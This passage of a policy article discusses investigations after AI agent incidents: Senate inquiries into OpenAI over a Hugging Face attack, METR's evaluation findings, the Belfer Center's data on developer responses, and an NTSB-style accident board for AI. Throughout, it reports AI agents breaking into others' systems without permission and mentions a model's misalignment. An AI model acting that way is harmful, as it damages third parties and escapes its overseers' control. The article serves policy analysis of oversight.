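Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Hawley also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing on 30 September. Altman declined, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Congress can go further and issue subpoenas, but only if a committee is willing to. Before the November elections, House Democrats were preparing to create an AI committee with subpoena power if they won control, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

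A congressional inquiry could cover subjects that METR's agreement excluded. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center, Toh (2026) argues that the government should examine systemic failures to inform regulation. That examination would include the warnings OpenAI received before July.

A lawsuit could also compel disclosure of records. In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order that would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case meritless. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask for internal documents and could also seek METR's drafts and notes. But developers may be more reluctant to invite outside evaluators if they expect the evaluators' drafts to end up in court.

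### What the evaluators asked for

METR's president, Chris Painter, presented METR's main findings to senators at the September hearing and told them that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have been observed to do. The written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), covers the Hugging Face attack, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate further incidents.

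In July, METR asked developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder. No one could answer METR's questions about the agents' motives and training from a regulator's form that collects only a date and a short description.

At the same hearing, Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development and for steps to keep models' reasoning open to human inspection. Evaluators stand to gain from such proposals, since Apollo charges for its evaluations and METR would get access that it now has to negotiate. Their requests about evidence are still well founded, because METR's findings about the agents' motives depended on reading their raw reasoning.

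### Whether companies act on outside findings

Disclosure is more useful if someone responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of those 211, 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

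The researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases led to binding action.

The study measures public responses, so it may miss fixes that companies made quietly. If companies had quietly acted on half of the 154 findings that got no public response, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Readers can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, which is a good reason to require companies to respond in writing. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote Charnock's paper in favour of wider access for evaluators, so the conclusion fits a position he already held.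 Publishing the list of findings and how the researchers classified each one would let others check the conclusion.

### What an accident board would add

Critics of METR's terms at OpenAI compared METR unfavourably with the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB decides what to investigate, can subpoena documents and testimony, and controls its final report, but it can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft.

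The board still needs the manufacturer's knowledge, which it gets through its party system. It invites organisations whose products or staff were involved, such as the aircraft maker, the airline and the pilots' union, to supply technical experts. The experts help establish the facts, working in groups led by the board's investigators. Lawyers and insurers may not take part, and parties may not release information without permission. Each party can submit proposed findings, which the board makes public. Only the board's staff write the analysis, and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

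In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers could still have explained the logs, but the board would have set the questions and dates. It could have examined OpenAI's safeguards and required the company to keep the research model available for experiments. OpenAI would have made its objections to the findings in a public submission, whereas METR received them as private comments. Hugging Face could also have been a party and supplied its attack log.

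The faulty environment at Irregular would have suited this system even better, because one investigator with records from Irregular, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could have established who set up the connection and how many runs used it.

Common Dreams quotes a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for a federal body of this kind, which could also work with outside experts such as METR. They would limit each investigation to a defined incident and protect some confidential information by law. The United States has already tried a weaker version in cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

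The comparison with aviation is limited because a plane crash is hard to hide, while an AI agent can break into a system without the public ever knowing. Senator Andy Kim warned at the September hearing that many incidents may never be reported. An AI accident board would therefore depend on mandatory reporting and on employees who are free to speak.

An AI board would also be harder to staff than the NTSB, which has roughly 400 employees for all forms of transport and can draw on a large aviation profession. The AI board would compete for a small pool of specialists against companies that pay far more. It might have to rely heavily on the developer's own experts, which would weaken the separation between board and developer that makes the party system work.

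Aviation law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could similarly read all of an agent's raw reasoning and publish only the passages relevant to the cause. Training methods are harder to handle, because they may be both part of the cause and the developer's most valuable secret.

The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times. An AI board would need to publish early findings and correct them later. It would also need agreements with other countries, since AISI is British and Irregular is based in Tel Aviv. AI has no equivalent of the aviation treaty that determines which country leads an investigation and lets the manufacturer's country take part.

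An accident board also needs someone to act on its advice. The US Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days. A similar rule for AI developers would address the gap the Belfer Center found, even if developers could still reject the advice.

### Objections to compulsion

The simplest objection is the burden on developers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outside access takes staff time and that developers may lack people with the right experience. They suggest standard procedures and a single liaison for the evaluators. METR's short investigation was a small burden for a company of OpenAI's size. The burden would be greater for a small developer, so a law could limit the heaviest duties to large companies, as California does. The Federation of American Scientists recommends reporting forms with room for plenty of detail but few required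 fields, so that fear of leaks doesn't deter companies from reporting.

Some senators worried that stricter rules would help China overtake American companies. That worry is a better argument against pausing development than against disclosure, because a company that kept its logs properly can hand them over after an incident without delaying its next model.

The effect on candour is a more serious concern. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to people trying to prevent the next incident. In September, for instance, Anthropic volunteered that one of its training choices had probably contributed to Mythos 5's misalignment. SB 53 would not have required that admission, and a company facing a lawsuit might not have made it.

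Aviation law reduces this problem by barring the NTSB's reports from lawsuits for damages while letting plaintiffs use the underlying facts. The same division between reports and facts would work for AI. Legal compulsion produces records, such as logs, prompts and configuration files, much more reliably than it produces honest explanations, so explanations need more legal protection.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, is also a risk. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that they expect to shape or that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to let government set the standards and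 to make audits mandatory and independent. They also want states to remain free to add stricter rules. OpenAI's support doesn't show that a bill is weak. That depends on who chooses the auditor, who sees the full report and what happens if a company refuses.

California has begun to regulate the evaluators as well. LaCasse reports that the state will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by 2028 and open a register of AI auditors by 2029. Unregistered firms won't be able to sell the audits the law covers. A register could exclude incompetent auditors, but expensive entry requirements could also exclude small nonprofits and favour large audit firms.

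It also matters which agency receives the reports. In 1975 the NTSB became fully independent of the Department of Transportation, whose conduct it sometimes has to criticise. The AI bills before Congress take the opposite approach. One would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Another would have the department accredit auditors, according to a news report carried by the same office. Commerce also houses CAISI, so the department would be investigating itself if one of CAISI's tests went wrong.
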